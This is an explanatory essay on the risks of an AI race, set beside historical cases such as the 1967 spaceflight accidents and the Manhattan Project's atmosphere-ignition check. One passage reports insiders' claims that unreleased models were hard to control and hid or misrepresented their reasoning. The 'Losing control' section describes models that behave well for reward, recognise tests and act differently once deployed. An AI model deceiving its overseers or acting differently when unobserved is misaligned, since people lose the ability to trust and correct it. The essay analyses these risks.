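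We can't use these accidents to measure how much racing adds to risk, because people remember the cases that went wrong. Organizations can also rush without a rival. When the space shuttle *Challenger* broke up in 1986, the United States was no longer racing anyone to the Moon, but the presidential commission found that pressure to fly more often had contributed to the accident.

The response to the 1967 accidents is more encouraging, although both countries paused crewed flights only after people had died. NASA redesigned the hatch and replaced much of the flammable material, and Soviet engineers reworked the parachute system. Neither country flew a crew again until October 1968, about a year and a half later, and the United States still landed on the Moon in 1969.

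### The bomb and the atmosphere

Before building an atomic bomb, the Manhattan Project's physicists checked whether one could destroy most life on Earth. In the summer of 1942 Edward Teller suggested that the bomb's heat might ignite the nitrogen in the air or the hydrogen in the oceans. Robert Oppenheimer took the idea seriously enough to travel across the country to discuss it with his superior, Arthur Compton. Hans Bethe soon found that Teller's calculation was wrong. Hot nitrogen would lose energy by radiation faster than fusion could replace it, so a reaction would die out.

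The physicists returned to the question at Los Alamos before the first test in July 1945. In a report completed in 1946, Teller and two colleagues again concluded that a self-sustaining reaction was very unlikely, but they recommended more work because the argument was complicated and the experimental evidence incomplete.

Even people who feared a Nazi bomb took time to check whether their own bomb could ignite the atmosphere. But the check took a few physicists a modest amount of time and did not delay the bomb, so it doesn't show what they would have done if safety had required a year's wait. They also judged the risk themselves, in secret, on behalf of the whole world. They were right in 1945 that the nitrogen in the air would not ignite, but in 1954 some of the best American weapon designers misjudged how lithium would behave in a hydrogen bomb.

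### The Pentagon's choice and the laboratories' doubts

In his January 2026 order to the Department of War, Pete Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He also told officials to weigh such risks as if the country were at war, and listed testing and certification among the possible "blockers" to remove.

The sentence is reasonable on a generous reading, since no AI system is perfectly aligned and a military that waited for perfection would never use one. Soldiers also die when useful equipment arrives late. But Hegseth gave no limit on how imperfect a system could be. A model that drafts bad memos and one that picks the wrong target are both imperfectly aligned, but speed justifies far more risk with the first. The US Navy later adopted the same trade-off in its AI strategy, according to The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook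 treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*. The Navy also wants AI agents that can work on warships when an enemy has cut off communications, which would make mistakes harder for anyone ashore to notice.

Hegseth assumed that caution slows development, an assumption built into most of the formal models. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* disputes this, arguing that clear rules reduce uncertainty for companies, and that environmental standards for cars encouraged new manufacturers such as Tesla and BYD. This is plausible for ordinary products but less convincing for the most advanced AI, because no one yet knows how to make it reliably safe, and a company that waits to find out will lose time.

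In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported that more than two dozen sources had described the companies' internal debates to the news site Axios. Many employees no longer believed that the companies' strongest unreleased models could be released safely. The sources said the models had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and that some had hidden their reasoning or given misleading accounts of it. Some insiders thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted companies to stop training new models.

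The sources were anonymous and may not be typical of the staff. They mostly feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety, which suggests that commercial competition worries them more directly than China does. But the companies had not released the models. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it had delayed training a recent model to improve security. Anthropic also acknowledged that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. A company can use an unreleased model to speed up its own research, so withholding it may do little to slow the race.

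### Losing control

Rendall and colleagues identify a third danger of an AI race, after being overtaken and starting a war: a state could finish first and then find that it can't control what it has built. This could happen because developers train AI by rewarding behaviour and can't fully tell what goals the training has produced. A model that behaves well to earn rewards may act differently once people rely on it, and current models can often recognize a test. A superintelligent system could harm people without hating them, perhaps because it needs the same resources they do.

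Experts disagree widely about how likely this is. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, 40 percent thought power-seeking AI had at least an even chance of emerging by 2043. Rendall and colleagues also quote a review from the same year, which concluded that it was hard to be very confident that such AI posed either a large risk to humanity's survival or none.

Racing would leave AI developers less time and money for safety research. Secrecy would make it harder for outsiders to check their work and for American and Chinese researchers to cooperate. Even if most developers were careful, the least cautious one might decide the outcome. Suppose ten developers each have a 10 percent chance of wrongly concluding that a dangerous system is safe. If their mistakes are independent, there is about a 65 percent chance that at least one of them makes that mistake and goes ahead.

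The earlier accidents were recoverable. Engineers could study the wreckage of Soyuz 1 and fix the parachute before anyone flew again. If people permanently lost control of a superintelligence, they might not get a second attempt, so stopping after the first disaster would not be enough.

### The case for a careful leader

The best argument for staying ahead is that someone less careful might otherwise develop the technology first. Aschenbrenner, who argues for racing, thinks a healthy lead would let the United States spend some of its extra time on safety. The model by Armstrong and colleagues supports this, since a leader with a larger margin can take more precautions without losing the race.

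But it matters how careful the leader remains while racing. Suppose a rival would have a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster, while a more careful developer would have a 10 percent chance if it took its time and a 25 percent chance if it hurried. If the careful developer hurries and has an 80 percent chance of winning, the overall risk is 26 percent, slightly below the 30 percent risk if it leaves the field to its rival. If hurrying instead raises its risk to 35 percent, the overall risk is 34 percent, and standing aside would be safer. If its lead is large enough that it would be just as likely to win without hurrying, the overall risk falls to 14 percent.

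Rendall and colleagues doubt that the United States would use a lead in this way. They think the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would be properly aligned, although Trump has since required rigorous testing of AI that the military and intelligence agencies use. A government that wants the largest possible lead will also be reluctant to give up any of it for safety, and even if it intends to, its rival has no way of knowing.

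Slowing down alone has its own dangers. Gan's catch-up model uses an 18-month scenario with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, which he treats as the top of a range. About three-quarters of the danger comes in the last three months, so a domestic rule that capped each month's risk would slow the leader mainly then. The rule would lower the leader's own chance of causing a catastrophe but give the follower time to build an equally advanced and very dangerous system. Gan calculates that the total risk to the world would rise.

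That result depends partly on assuming that the follower learns about safety half as fast as the leader. In the scenario, a year of safety research reduces the leader's later danger by about 64 percent and the follower's by only about 40 percent. No one has measured such a difference between American and Chinese developers. If the follower were just as careful, slowing down at home would look less risky. Gan prefers that both countries pause while continuing safety research.

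Governments could also share what they learn about safety without slowing down. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone from using a nuclear weapon without a code. Rendall and colleagues suggest sharing solutions to the alignment problem in the same way, because no state wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence. Risk compensation is a reason to take some care over what to share, since a method that made AI only somewhat safer could persuade a cautious rival to deploy a system it would otherwise have kept switched off.
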